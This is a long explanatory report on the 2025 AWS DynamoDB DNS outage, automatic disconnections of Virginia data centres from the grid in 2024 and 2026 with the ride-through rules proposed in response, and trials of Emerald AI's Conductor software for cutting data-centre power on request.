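Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the first fault to DynamoDB's DNS records. (AWS said that day that they did so at 12:26 AM, according to The Nation's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region*.) An alarm had pointed to the cause, but that one team had hundreds of alarms going off and took 15 minutes to find the right one. The plans had long random identifiers that tired people found hard to tell apart. Howard concludes that adding an alarm after every incident makes the next big incident harder to interpret. Surfing Complexity (2025) praises his candour but points out that his closing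 lessons don't address how to design the system so that responders can diagnose it more easily.

AWS had designed the Enactor to work in any emergency, so many of the tools for repairing DNS relied on it. When the Enactor failed, the team first had to get some of these tools working again, which it did by 1:15 AM.

The lease manager was even harder to recover, because AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several measures cautiously to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 AM, almost two hours after the collapse began, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, which allowed the leases to complete. People also had to decide which work mattered most. Later that morning, when servers were still scarce, the Lambda team held back background jobs so that requests that someone was waiting on could go first.

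AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. More than four-fifths of that time came after the DNS repair.

### Services outside AWS

AWS's accounts of the outage describe a fault that had been present for some time and that an unusual delay exposed. Earlier reports got the cause wrong, including NPR's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025), which blamed an error in a software update to DynamoDB.

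Several of the affected services handle money. NPR lists the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase and the payment app Venmo among the companies that reported disruption. The BBC's *Amazon apologises to customers impacted by huge AWS outage* reports that some Lloyds Bank customers in Britain had problems until mid-afternoon. ITPro (2025) reported that the British tax authority also confirmed problems with its services. United Airlines acknowledged trouble with its website. Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, relaying CNBC, says that some United and Delta passengers could not find bookings, check in or drop off bags. These failures affected customer services, not air traffic control or the exchanges themselves.

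User complaints give a rough idea of the outage's scale. The day after it began, Salina Post (2025) reported that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, had received over 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) says that the company Ookla later put the total above 17 million and called the outage the most disruptive of the year. The number of people affected may differ from these totals because one person can file several reports and many affected people file none.

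The outage was also unusual for AWS. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84 per cent over the previous year and 99.95 per cent over five years. The one-year figure means about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this outage.

### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors in every region because engineers knew by then that the same race condition could occur in any of them. They finished at 5:38 AM, almost six hours after the failure. This was a safe fallback because DNS keeps its last records when no new plan arrives. AWS could not easily add capacity while they were off, but it installs capacity well before it needs it.

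The team had a fix by 22 October and had the automation running again in all regions by 28 October. Ordinary tests are poor at finding a race, since a test may run a million times without the events occurring in the order that triggers it. The team instead wrote a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach, which software searches for states that break a rule. The original design was sound, but later changes to the code had introduced the race, so a formal check of the original design would not have caught it. Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped compare the model with the code that had been running that night. It also helped search the logs, where it at first mistook an effect of the failure for its cause.

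In its summary, AWS also promised tests of the lease manager's recovery and protections against applying a wrong plan, though it didn't describe the protections. Two other remedies cap what the automation can do, much like a rate limit. One is a "velocity control mechanism" for Network Load Balancer, which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. AWS had already set a similar limit for human operators. After an outage of its storage service in 2017, it changed its processes so that technicians could not remove too much server capacity too fast, according to AWSInsider (2017). In the example with three zones, a cap of one zone would have kept the application running. But if two zones really are broken, the cap will keep some traffic going to machines that can't respond. The cap also applies to each load balancer separately, so thousands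 of them could still remove a lot of capacity together.

The other cap will make the systems that distribute data within EC2 accept less new work as their queues grow, which is meant to keep a backlog from becoming an overload. It is not publicly known whether either cap is now in service.

Howard describes a slower change that AWS had begun before the outage. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some customers. Each cell will have its own DNS name and its own system for managing it, so a bad update would cut off one cell and not the whole region. Customers have to update their software before AWS can finish the move.

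He is less sure about splitting urgent updates from routine ones. Routine changes could go out over hours, with more checking, while a fast path stayed free for emergencies. But AWS would then seldom use the fast path, and might discover in an emergency that it no longer worked.

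## Data centres leaving the Virginia power grid, 2024 to 2026

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) from the power grid after a routine fault on a transmission line. On 22 July 2026, after another such fault, they stopped drawing about 3,800 MW. The data centres' backup power systems had switched the load to on-site batteries and generators.

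These backup systems follow fixed rules. They compare the incoming voltage with thresholds that manufacturers and owners chose beforehand, and they act without human approval. Published accounts of the two events mention no machine learning. In the AWS outage, one company owned all the programs that interacted, but here the data centres owned the backup systems and a utility, Dominion Energy, owned the lines. A third organisation, PJM, runs the electric system in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to Utility Dive.

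### Why a sudden loss of demand disturbs a grid

Power lines store hardly any electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. American generators spin at a speed that keeps the current at 60 hertz. When demand suddenly falls, power stations at first keep producing as much as before, and the surplus energy speeds up the generators and raises the frequency. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Utilities connect capacitor banks to hold up the voltage on heavily loaded lines, and once the load has gone, these banks push the voltage too high until someone disconnects them.

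Utilities have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but according to NS Energy's account of NERC's review of the 2024 event, they had not planned for losing that much demand at once. A planned reduction in computing load can help a grid that is short of power, but in these events the operators had no warning.

### How a backup system decides to switch

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage in the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. During the dip, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs a data centre's computers from batteries or a flywheel.

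Computers need the same power whatever the grid voltage, so a UPS has to draw more current when the voltage falls. Let $\ell$ be the load on the UPS as a fraction of its rating, and $v$ the grid voltage as a fraction of normal. The current it draws, as a fraction of its rated current, is then roughly $\ell / v$. The UPS switches to battery when this exceeds the most its input circuits can take:

$$\frac{\ell}{v} > i_{\max}$$

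Suppose the limit is 1.2 times the rated current. A UPS running at 90 per cent of its rating will switch when the voltage falls below 75 per cent of normal, but one running at 60 per cent will not switch until the voltage falls below 50 per cent. Two identical systems can therefore react differently to the same dip because one carries a heavier load.

Schneider Electric, which makes uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), described the voltage thresholds for its equipment at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). With the older software, a UPS stays on the grid indefinitely between 85 and 115 per cent of normal voltage and always switches to battery below 50 per cent. Between 50 and 85 per cent, whether it switches depends on the model and the load. Once the voltage has been stable for a second, the UPS moves the load back to the grid, by default over ten seconds.

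Other designs stay off the grid much longer. A rotary UPS has a flywheel and a diesel engine, and after a dip someone usually has to switch the load back by hand. Some data centres also have a controller that counts dips. NS Energy gives the typical setting as three dips within a minute. If $t_k$ is the time of dip number $k$, the controller moves the data centre to backup power at the first dip for which

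$$t_k - t_{k-2} \le 60 \text{ seconds}$$

and the data centre stays there until a person reconnects it. Owners presumably want to be on their own generators before an unsteady supply fails altogether. With a rotary UPS or a dip counter, the controller takes the load off the grid by itself, and the grid has to wait for a person to bring it back.

### 10 July 2024: six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 PM a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a lasting short circuit. Breakers disconnected the line and then automatically tried to reconnect it. Utilities set breakers to do this because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear within moments. This one did not, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another voltage dip. Dominion counts six dips in 82 seconds, one from the original fault and five from the attempts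 to reconnect. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

About 1,260 MW of the 1,500 MW sustained loss came at the third dip, and that load stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the counting rule. If the dips had been evenly spaced, the third would have come about 33 seconds after the first, well inside the rule's one-minute window. After a single dip, the data centres with ordinary battery systems would probably have reconnected within seconds.

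The breakers and the counters both worked as their owners intended. Reconnecting a line several times is sensible if most faults are brief, and disconnecting a data centre after several dips is sensible if the supply looks unreliable. But the breakers' repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused the dips that triggered the counters. Perrow calls this sort of unplanned effect between parts "interactive complexity".

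The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and Dominion's operators disconnected nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to lower it. They could not override the backup systems, which were on the customers' side of the connection. The data centres' own staff could not have reviewed the backup systems' decisions either, because each took a fraction of a second.

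PJM lists another loss of about 1,500 MW of load on 17 February 2025, and by February 2026 Dominion had recorded several events of 500 to 1,700 MW. All followed faults in which the utility's line protection worked as designed. The load took more than three hours to return in the first two events, but in the others most of it was back in about 1 to 15 minutes. Some data centres stayed on the grid throughout, and their distance from the fault did not explain why.

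### 22 July 2026: two drops, a minute apart

The 2026 event began when one of a pair of conductors on a 230 kV line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings, including this timeline.

| Time (AM) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
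| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Breakers at each end try again and fail |
| 7:56:33 | First drop in demand: 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The final attempts fail and the line stays off |
| 7:57:40 | Second drop: 1,099 MW; a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 7:57:54 to 7:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
| 7:59:05 to 7:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower the voltage, connect |

PJM and Dominion attribute the second drop to the first. When 2,970 MW of demand disappeared, the voltage rose, which caused more backup systems to switch. This would make the second drop a small cascade, in which equipment that had stayed on the grid through the original fault left because other data centres had left.

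The breakers made their last two attempts 15 and 10 seconds before the second drop, so further dips may also have caused some data centres to leave. The first drop followed several dips, which is what a counting rule would produce, though PJM attributes the event only to how the data centres handle abnormal voltage in general.

The two drops add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total of about 3,800 MW that PJM gives. Between 7:56 and 7:57, demand fell by 3,869 MW in Dominion's zone and by 3,779 MW across the whole of PJM. Neither company has published an explanation for the difference. Some battery systems may have returned to the grid before the second drop, making the amount missing at any one moment less than the sum. The clocks or the sampling may also disagree. PJM recorded its fall of 3,779 MW by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's second drop, even though the first drop was only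 2,970 MW. This uncertainty makes it harder to establish cause and effect from the published times.

### Whether the loss could have kept growing

Dividing the second drop by the first gives a rough measure of how strongly the loss fed on itself:

$$r = \frac{1{,}099}{2{,}970} \approx 0.37$$

If every drop caused another one $r$ times as large, a first drop of $D$ would lead to a total loss of

$$D(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{D}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1)$$

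With $D = 2{,}970$ this comes to about 4,700 MW, and the third drop would have been about 400 MW. Dominion's timeline shows no third drop, perhaps because the capacitor banks had begun to disconnect and the voltage was falling.

With a ratio above one, each drop would be larger than the one before, and the loss would grow until something brought the voltage down or no sensitive data centres remained on the grid. The data centres in the two affected areas, Loudoun and Prince William counties, have maximum loads of 4,248 and 2,186 MW, although they may not reach these at the same time. The loss in July was therefore more than half of what the two areas could lose.

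The ratio of 0.37 describes one morning and is not a property of the grid. It would be higher if more data centres had thresholds just above the normal voltage, and lower if capacitor banks disconnected sooner. If the last two dips caused part of the second drop, 0.37 overstates the effect of high voltage. If the ratio were above one, operators could do little about it by hand, since only 67 seconds separated the two drops.

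### How serious the 2026 event was

Soon afterwards, PJM stated on its own news site, PJM Inside Lines, that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts", though it reported a large imbalance and large swings in voltage and frequency (*PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*). The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. This rise was about twice that of 2024, while the lost demand was two and a half times as large. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

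PJM took a more serious view in November, when it described such load transfers as "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid" in *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the first describes what happened and the second what could have happened, but by November PJM was also arguing for a new rule. The frequency was never close to a dangerous level. PJM's draft rule would require data centres to run normally at up to 61.2 Hz, and the rise in July used less than a tenth of the margin below that limit. The second drop and the growth in the number of data centres are stronger grounds for concern. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

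If thousands of megawatts of load came back at once, the operators would have the opposite problem, too little generation. PJM's plan for early 2027 is to develop a limit on how fast large computing sites may change their demand.

### NERC's alert and the Texas events

Before the 2026 event, NERC had already warned that grid companies didn't know how data centres would behave. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest warning, which listed "Essential Actions" but did not create binding rules. NERC (2026) addressed these actions to grid companies that had large computing sites or might be asked to connect one, and asked them to act before the request arrived. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, the companies were to find out how fast each site can change its demand, how its protective equipment responds to disturbances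 and what backup power it has, and to set up direct lines of communication for emergencies.

SAN also reports that NERC, following up on an earlier alert from September 2025, evaluated 33,282 MW of data centre load already in operation. For 25,504 MW of it, or 77 per cent, the grid companies' modelling tools could not predict how the data centres would behave in a disturbance. An operator who cannot predict whether a site will stay connected cannot work out beforehand how much demand a given fault will remove.

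Dominion's experience helps to explain why prediction is hard. Among its customers, data centres owned by the same company sometimes responded differently to similar dips. Dominion had good measurements at its substations but could not tell apart data centres that shared one. By February 2026 it had installed meters at the connection points of 51 data centres, and it concluded that no one could determine how an individual site behaved without such measurements.

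The grid operator ERCOT has had similar losses in Texas. The most direct record is a presentation by ERCOT engineer Patrick Gravois at NERC's conference, which lists events since 2023 in which large customers dropped off the grid after a fault. Most involved only cryptocurrency mines. Three involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors, and one, on 24 June 2025, involved both oil and gas sites and cryptocurrency mines. NERC has published reviews of events in both Texas and Virginia, according to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026). NERC's president, Jim Robb, told regulators that "large data center loads" had amplified instability in both states (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026), but the Texas loads on Gravois's list were mainly cryptocurrency mines. The Texas record therefore supports the general point that electronic loads are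 sensitive to dips, but it is weaker evidence about the backup systems of ordinary data centres.

### Proposed rules for staying connected

The obvious remedy is to require ride-through, meaning that data centres stay connected to the grid during brief voltage or frequency disturbances. Grid operators had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019.

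In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve binding rules of this kind. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to propose a first set of standards for large computing sites by the end of the year and to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

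By August 2026, NERC had decided to leave minimum ride-through times out of its first set of standards and add them in 2027. The drafts it released for comment that month covered connection studies, modelling data, communications, coordination of protective equipment and disturbance monitoring (NERC, 2026). NERC also planned to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, which would make them directly answerable under its standards for the first time. In April it had proposed including sites of 20 MW or more, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), but by August it had raised the threshold to 50 MW.

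The proposal PJM filed on 16 November includes ride-through times and applies to sites of 50 MW or more. PJM asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing data centres would have a year from that date to comply, or a year from the start of commercial operation if that is later. The numbers below come from PJM's September draft, *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), so the filed version may differ.

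| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | none |
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | indefinitely |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site could take less power during a voltage dip, but it would have to return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Between 50 and 90 per cent of normal voltage, it could reduce its demand only in proportion to the voltage. At 70 per cent voltage, the site could take 70 per cent of its usual power from the grid and the rest from its batteries. Its current would then stay the same, which would avoid the overload that makes the UPS disconnect from the grid.

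The draft also forbids data centres from disconnecting merely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If equipment limits make a counter necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

Under these terms, data centres would have had to stay on the grid in July 2024. Each dip took the voltage below 50 per cent but lasted less than 0.07 seconds, well under the 0.25 seconds in the table. Even the exception for counters would just have covered six dips in 82 seconds. In 2026 Dominion's equipment cleared each fault in two or three cycles of the current, or 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, so the time limits for a single dip would also have applied.

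The draft rule gives less protection against a second drop like the one in 2026. A site may leave the grid once the voltage has stayed above 110 per cent for one second, but operators took minutes to correct the high voltage. The rule would therefore work mainly by preventing the first drop, which would depend on most large data centres complying.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares PJM's plan with ERCOT's approved ride-through rule for Texas. The voltage limits are similar, but ERCOT exempts sites that were operating, or had approval to start, by 14 November 2025. A similar exemption in Virginia would have left out many of the data centres that caused the losses. By February 2026, Dominion already required customers above 50 MW to ride through six dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds. The requirement did not prevent the July event, but Dominion has not said how many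 of the data centres that left the grid were subject to it.

PJM's rule is still a proposal. PJM had planned to include it in its answer to a June 2026 order in which FERC asked six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), the comment periods on those answers were still open on 1 December.

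### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded to NERC's alert in May by asking for rules that "do not single out one industry". It also wanted NERC to take account of what data centre equipment can and cannot do. Developers in Texas had complained that ERCOT's rule covered computing sites but not other large customers.

Some evidence from Texas supports the complaint that data centres are being singled out, since factories and oil and gas sites also dropped off the grid there. ERCOT replied that computing sites are growing fastest and are mostly more sensitive, and that it intends to propose rules for other large customers later. The complaint is weaker in Virginia, because NERC found that the entire 1,500 MW of load lost in 2024 came from data centres.

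The evidence on the limits of the equipment is mixed. Schneider's older software would not meet PJM's draft requirements, because it waits a second and then restores the load over ten, taking about ten seconds to reach 90 per cent. Schneider says that updated software lets the same equipment reach 90 per cent in 0.3 seconds and draw on the grid and the battery together during a dip. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and other designs, such as rotary systems that someone has to switch back by hand, may need more than new software. Some Texas developers told ERCOT that they could meet its requirements with small changes. ERCOT's final rule allows sites to draw up to 150 per cent of their normal maximum current during a dip, up from 125 per cent in the version that Gravois presented in February. PJM was also considering extensions to its one-year deadline when it published its draft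 in September.

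## Computing that slows down when the grid is short of power

Data centres can cut their demand on request when a heatwave or the loss of a power station leaves a grid short of electricity, whereas the Virginia data centres left the grid without being asked. Emerald AI's program Conductor cuts demand by slowing or pausing computing jobs, so each of its decisions deliberately affects both the data centre and the grid. It is a learned controller because it relies on a model that engineers trained to predict each job's power use and speed, but people wrote the policies that choose between jobs. Once a request arrives, Conductor acts without waiting for approval.

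### From a request to a slower job

A request from a utility or grid operator specifies the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how quickly the site must lower its power and raise it again. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, describe how Conductor responds:

1. It reads a tag on each job that states how much delay the job tolerates. Their trial in Phoenix used four tags, which allowed a job's average speed over three to six hours to fall by 0, 10, 25 or 50 per cent.
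2. The model predicts what would happen to each job's power and speed if Conductor capped the power of its chips, paused it or gave it fewer chips.
3. Conductor applies a combination that should reach the target and keep every job within its tag.

In later trials Conductor also kept comparing the measured power with the target, because jobs started and finished throughout.

A power cap takes effect almost at once and usually slows jobs only a little. Pausing saves more power, but a training job has to save its progress first. Policies also differ in how they divide the slowdown among jobs. A "greedy" policy slows the most flexible jobs the most and leaves as many others as possible unaffected, while a "fair" policy slows each job in proportion to what it can tolerate.

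Carbon-aware computing applies the same method to a different signal, the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. Flexible jobs run more when wind and solar power are plentiful. This doesn't always help a strained grid, since electricity can be clean while a local line is overloaded.

### A worked example

Suppose a 100 MW site has to cut its demand by 25 per cent for three hours. All the numbers here are invented.

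| Load | Before | During the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other overheads | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Urgent jobs, such as answering users | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Jobs that can slow down | 30 MW | 21 MW |
| Jobs that can pause | 20 MW | 4 MW |
| Total | 100 MW | 75 MW |

The controller caps the slowable jobs, which lowers their power by 30 per cent and saves 9 MW, then pauses enough other jobs to save another 16 MW. If $S$ is the slowable load, $s$ the share of its power that slowing can save, and $P$ the pausable load, the site can deliver a cut $C$ only if

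$$C \le sS + P$$

Here the site can cut at most $0.3 \times 30 + 20 = 29$ MW, which is 4 MW more than its target. But this limit depends on which jobs are running. If 5 MW of pausable jobs finish and urgent jobs take their place, the limit drops to 24 MW, 1 MW below the target. The site must then miss its target or slow a job that it promised to protect.

Pausing 16 MW of jobs for three hours also postpones 48 megawatt-hours of computing. With 8 MW of spare capacity afterwards, the site would need six hours to catch up. If the site normally runs at full capacity, later jobs have to wait.

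### The Phoenix trial

Colangelo and colleagues tested Conductor in May 2025 on 256 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. They used four mixes of jobs, each with between half and nine-tenths training and fine-tuning. The rest was inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers.

Two local utilities helped set the terms for tests on two days. Conductor had to reduce the cluster's power to 25 per cent below its average over 15 minutes, hold it there for three hours, then restore it over 15 minutes without exceeding the earlier level. It succeeded both times. The team also re-enacted a Californian emergency from 2020, with a 15 per cent cut followed by another 10 per cent. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within the slowdown its tag allowed. The model's power predictions were typically off by about 4.5 per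 cent.

The trial's design made success easier. Emerald AI and its partners chose the jobs and the tags, so no paying customer had to wait. In the mix with the least slack, 14 of the 32 machines ran protected jobs, 14 ran jobs that could lose half their speed and 4 ran jobs that could lose a quarter. If every job had slowed as far as its tag allowed, total work would have fallen by 25 per cent, matching the required cut in power. A power cap usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power, so the target was achievable from the start. The team had also measured each job's behaviour beforehand.

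The 25 per cent cut was in the power drawn by the GPUs, which the team read from the chips themselves. If GPUs used 60 per cent of a site's electricity and nothing else changed, the site's total would fall by only 15 per cent.

Emerald AI employed ten of the paper's fifteen authors. The others worked for Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The utilities helped set the terms of the test, which makes it somewhat less likely that the test was easy, but the company selling the software ran the evaluation. A version of the paper later appeared in *Nature Energy*.

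### London, Virginia and Chicago

A trial in London in December 2025 dealt with some of these weaknesses. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that staff at EPRI and at National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, sent requests through a web portal without telling Emerald AI in advance what they would be. Jobs started and finished at random. Conductor learned how unfamiliar jobs responded as it ran, and meters on the racks were used to check the readings from the chips. The jobs were again test jobs, run on 96 GPUs that the cloud company Nebius was just bringing into service.

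Conductor met every one of more than 200 power targets. In a re-enactment of August 2019, when Britain lost two large power plants after a lightning strike, it cut power by 30 per cent within 40 seconds. A 40 per cent cut took about a minute. The plants failed within seconds in 2019, so a 40-second response could help a grid to recover but could not stop the first fall in frequency. In longer tests Conductor held cuts for up to ten hours, and the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 per cent of their normal performance in a ten-hour test. It also followed a carbon signal that changed every five minutes.

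National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated grid events, but the full report lists 22 events that together contained more than 200 targets. Twenty-two is the better measure of how many separate situations Conductor faced. The cluster drew 130 kW, less than a seven-hundredth of the 100 MW site in the example. Emerald AI and its partners planned a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, called Aurora, for 2026, and expect cooling to be harder to coordinate there.

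Faster control is possible on a small scale. In a panel presentation, Zhou showed 50 GPUs closely following a requested power level that changed every half second.

Data centers can't delay users' inference requests for several hours, but they can send them to another site. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes a test with two 60-kilowatt clusters, in Ashburn, Virginia, and in Chicago. Emerald AI capped the power of the Ashburn chips for three hours, and a program that routes requests by response time sent more of them to Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kilowatts as it took on the work. Both cities are in PJM's region, so the move could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia but would do much less for a shortage across all of PJM.

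### Google's agreements with utilities

Google had already postponed less urgent work, such as processing YouTube videos, when the grid was under strain in Belgium and Taiwan, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. In 2024 it reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha, Nebraska. A US Department of Energy report that year found no other American data centres that adjusted their operation to the grid, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

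Agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority followed in 2025. Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that by March 2026 Google had contracts with five utilities for cuts totalling 1,000 MW. The contracts let Google limit or shift some machine-learning work, and in return new data centres can connect sooner. Google has promised the 1,000 MW but has not published a record of cuts on that scale. Nor has it explained in these announcements whether a learned or a fixed-rule program selects the work, or whether staff approve each cut.

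Google was more cautious when it wrote to MISO, another American grid operator, in February 2026. It called flexibility a finite resource to use sparingly, mainly in or just before emergencies (Barnard 2026, *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job*). OpenAI has since agreed to make 1,000 MW of a planned 3,200 MW site in Georgia flexible. Most such arrangements were still pilots or one-off deals in October 2026, according to CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. Data centres surveyed by EPRI estimated that they could cut their peak power by 10 to 30 per cent, so the 25 per cent cut in Phoenix would be ambitious for many sites.

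### Backup power by federal order

In the summer of 2026, PJM prepared to use a different method, in which people would order data centres to run on their own backup power. PJM expected a heatwave and asked the federal government for emergency authority on 27 June, which the Department of Energy granted three days later.

On 2 July demand reached an estimated record of 168,158 MW, while breakdowns kept about 18,100 MW of generation out of service. PJM first called on customers it pays in advance to reduce their use, and estimated that they cut about 6,113 MW. That evening it warned large customers in parts of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. that they might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. Micek (2026) reports that PJM never gave the order to switch.

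The government extended the authority the next day. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) allowed PJM to direct large sites to run their backup generators or batteries, but only as a last resort, just before or during cuts to ordinary customers. The order exempted hospitals, air traffic control, water treatment and similar services. If PJM used the authority, it had to send the department a list of the sites within a day. The order expired on 7 July. A further order covered a second heatwave, from 14 to 21 July, according to Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (2026).

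This route kept people in charge of each step. PJM had to ask, the government had to agree, and PJM staff would have had to issue a warning and then an order. Forecasts of hot weather arrive days ahead, so there was time for these steps. After the sudden loss of a power station, 15 minutes could be too long, and a program like Conductor would have an advantage.

Conductor delays computing, while backup generators let all the jobs continue but burn fuel and pollute the air nearby. On-site generation could also provide five times as much relief to the grid as shifting computing, according to an analysis by the think tank Ember reported in pv magazine's *Behind-the-meter generation could deliver five times more grid relief* (2026).

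### Who sets the priorities and who bears the loss

With Conductor, the grid operator decides when power must fall and by how much, and the software selects which jobs will use less. People influence that selection beforehand by setting the tags and choosing the policy. In Phoenix, Emerald AI and its partners set the tags, while in London, Conductor took its priorities from the cluster's existing job scheduler.

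In commercial use, the owner of a job knows best how urgent it is, but has an incentive to call it urgent if flexibility earns nothing. Colangelo and colleagues accept that customers will need cheaper or more plentiful computing in exchange for flexibility. Even then, the tags would reflect what customers pay for, which may differ from what matters to the public. A university's medical study might wait while an advertising company's model keeps training, and the grid operator would have no way of knowing.

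A data centre's contract with the grid operator determines who first bears the loss when its power is reduced. Under a "non-firm" connection in Great Britain, the site gets connected sooner, but the operator may cut its supply by up to 100 per cent when the network is under stress, usually without compensation. A site that sells flexibility as a service is paid for each agreed reduction. In both cases, the data centre company can pass some of the loss on to the people whose computing jobs it delays.

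Some specialists doubt that companies will accept this trade. Utility Dive quotes David Mytton, who works on data centre energy use, dismissing the idea as academic research "completely disconnected from commercial realities". The contracts signed since then are evidence against his view, because long waits for a grid connection have made flexibility worth more. But they don't yet show how companies will behave when a cut in power interrupts valuable work.

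### Many sites at once

If forty sites like the one in the example each cut 25 MW in response to the same request, demand would fall by 1,000 MW. Over 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, that is about 67 MW per minute, which power stations can follow. Over 40 seconds, as in London, it is equivalent to 1,500 MW per minute. A cut that fast would help just after a large power station fails, but a false or duplicated request could cause the same kind of sudden surplus as the unplanned disconnections in Virginia.

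The return can also create a new peak if all forty sites resume work the moment the request ends and start catching up. The Phoenix terms prevented this by limiting the speed of the return and the level afterwards. A grid operator could also give each site a different time to return. A site's controller can't stagger the returns by itself because it has no information about what the other sites are doing.

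No trial has tested a response on this scale. Colangelo and colleagues studied one cluster and say that larger deployments are needed to understand the effects on a whole grid. They also cite an estimate that the United States could connect up to 100,000 MW of new data centres without much new generation or transmission, if those centres cut their power use by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026) objects that the estimate uses a coarse model of flexibility and ignores the limits on how much power each line can carry. Those limits matter because forty sites behind the same overloaded line could greatly relieve it but might not help with a shortage elsewhere.

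### Checking the response

A utility can measure the power a site draws, but not the power it would have drawn without the request. The size of a cut is

$$R = B - P$$

where $P$ is the measured power and $B$ is the baseline, an estimate of normal use. A site that expects a request could run extra jobs beforehand to raise its baseline, and then claim a large cut by returning to normal. PJM needs 60 days to confirm how much its paying customers reduced their demand, so its figure of 6,113 MW for 2 July was only a preliminary estimate.

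A fixed ceiling is easier to check because nobody has to estimate a baseline. If the example site agrees to stay below 75 MW, a meter at its grid connection shows at once whether it has done so. The meter also covers cooling and everything else that the chip readings leave out. It doesn't show whether the site slowed its jobs, sent them to another city or started a generator, so a utility concerned about local air quality or a neighbouring grid would need that information from the data centre.

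Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that utilities and data centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines. Emerald AI's alliance with Google and Nvidia proposes standard performance measures and sharing of operating data. Engadget calls the alliance a lobbying arm for the technology industry, though Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, also wants regulators to hold data centres to their commitments.

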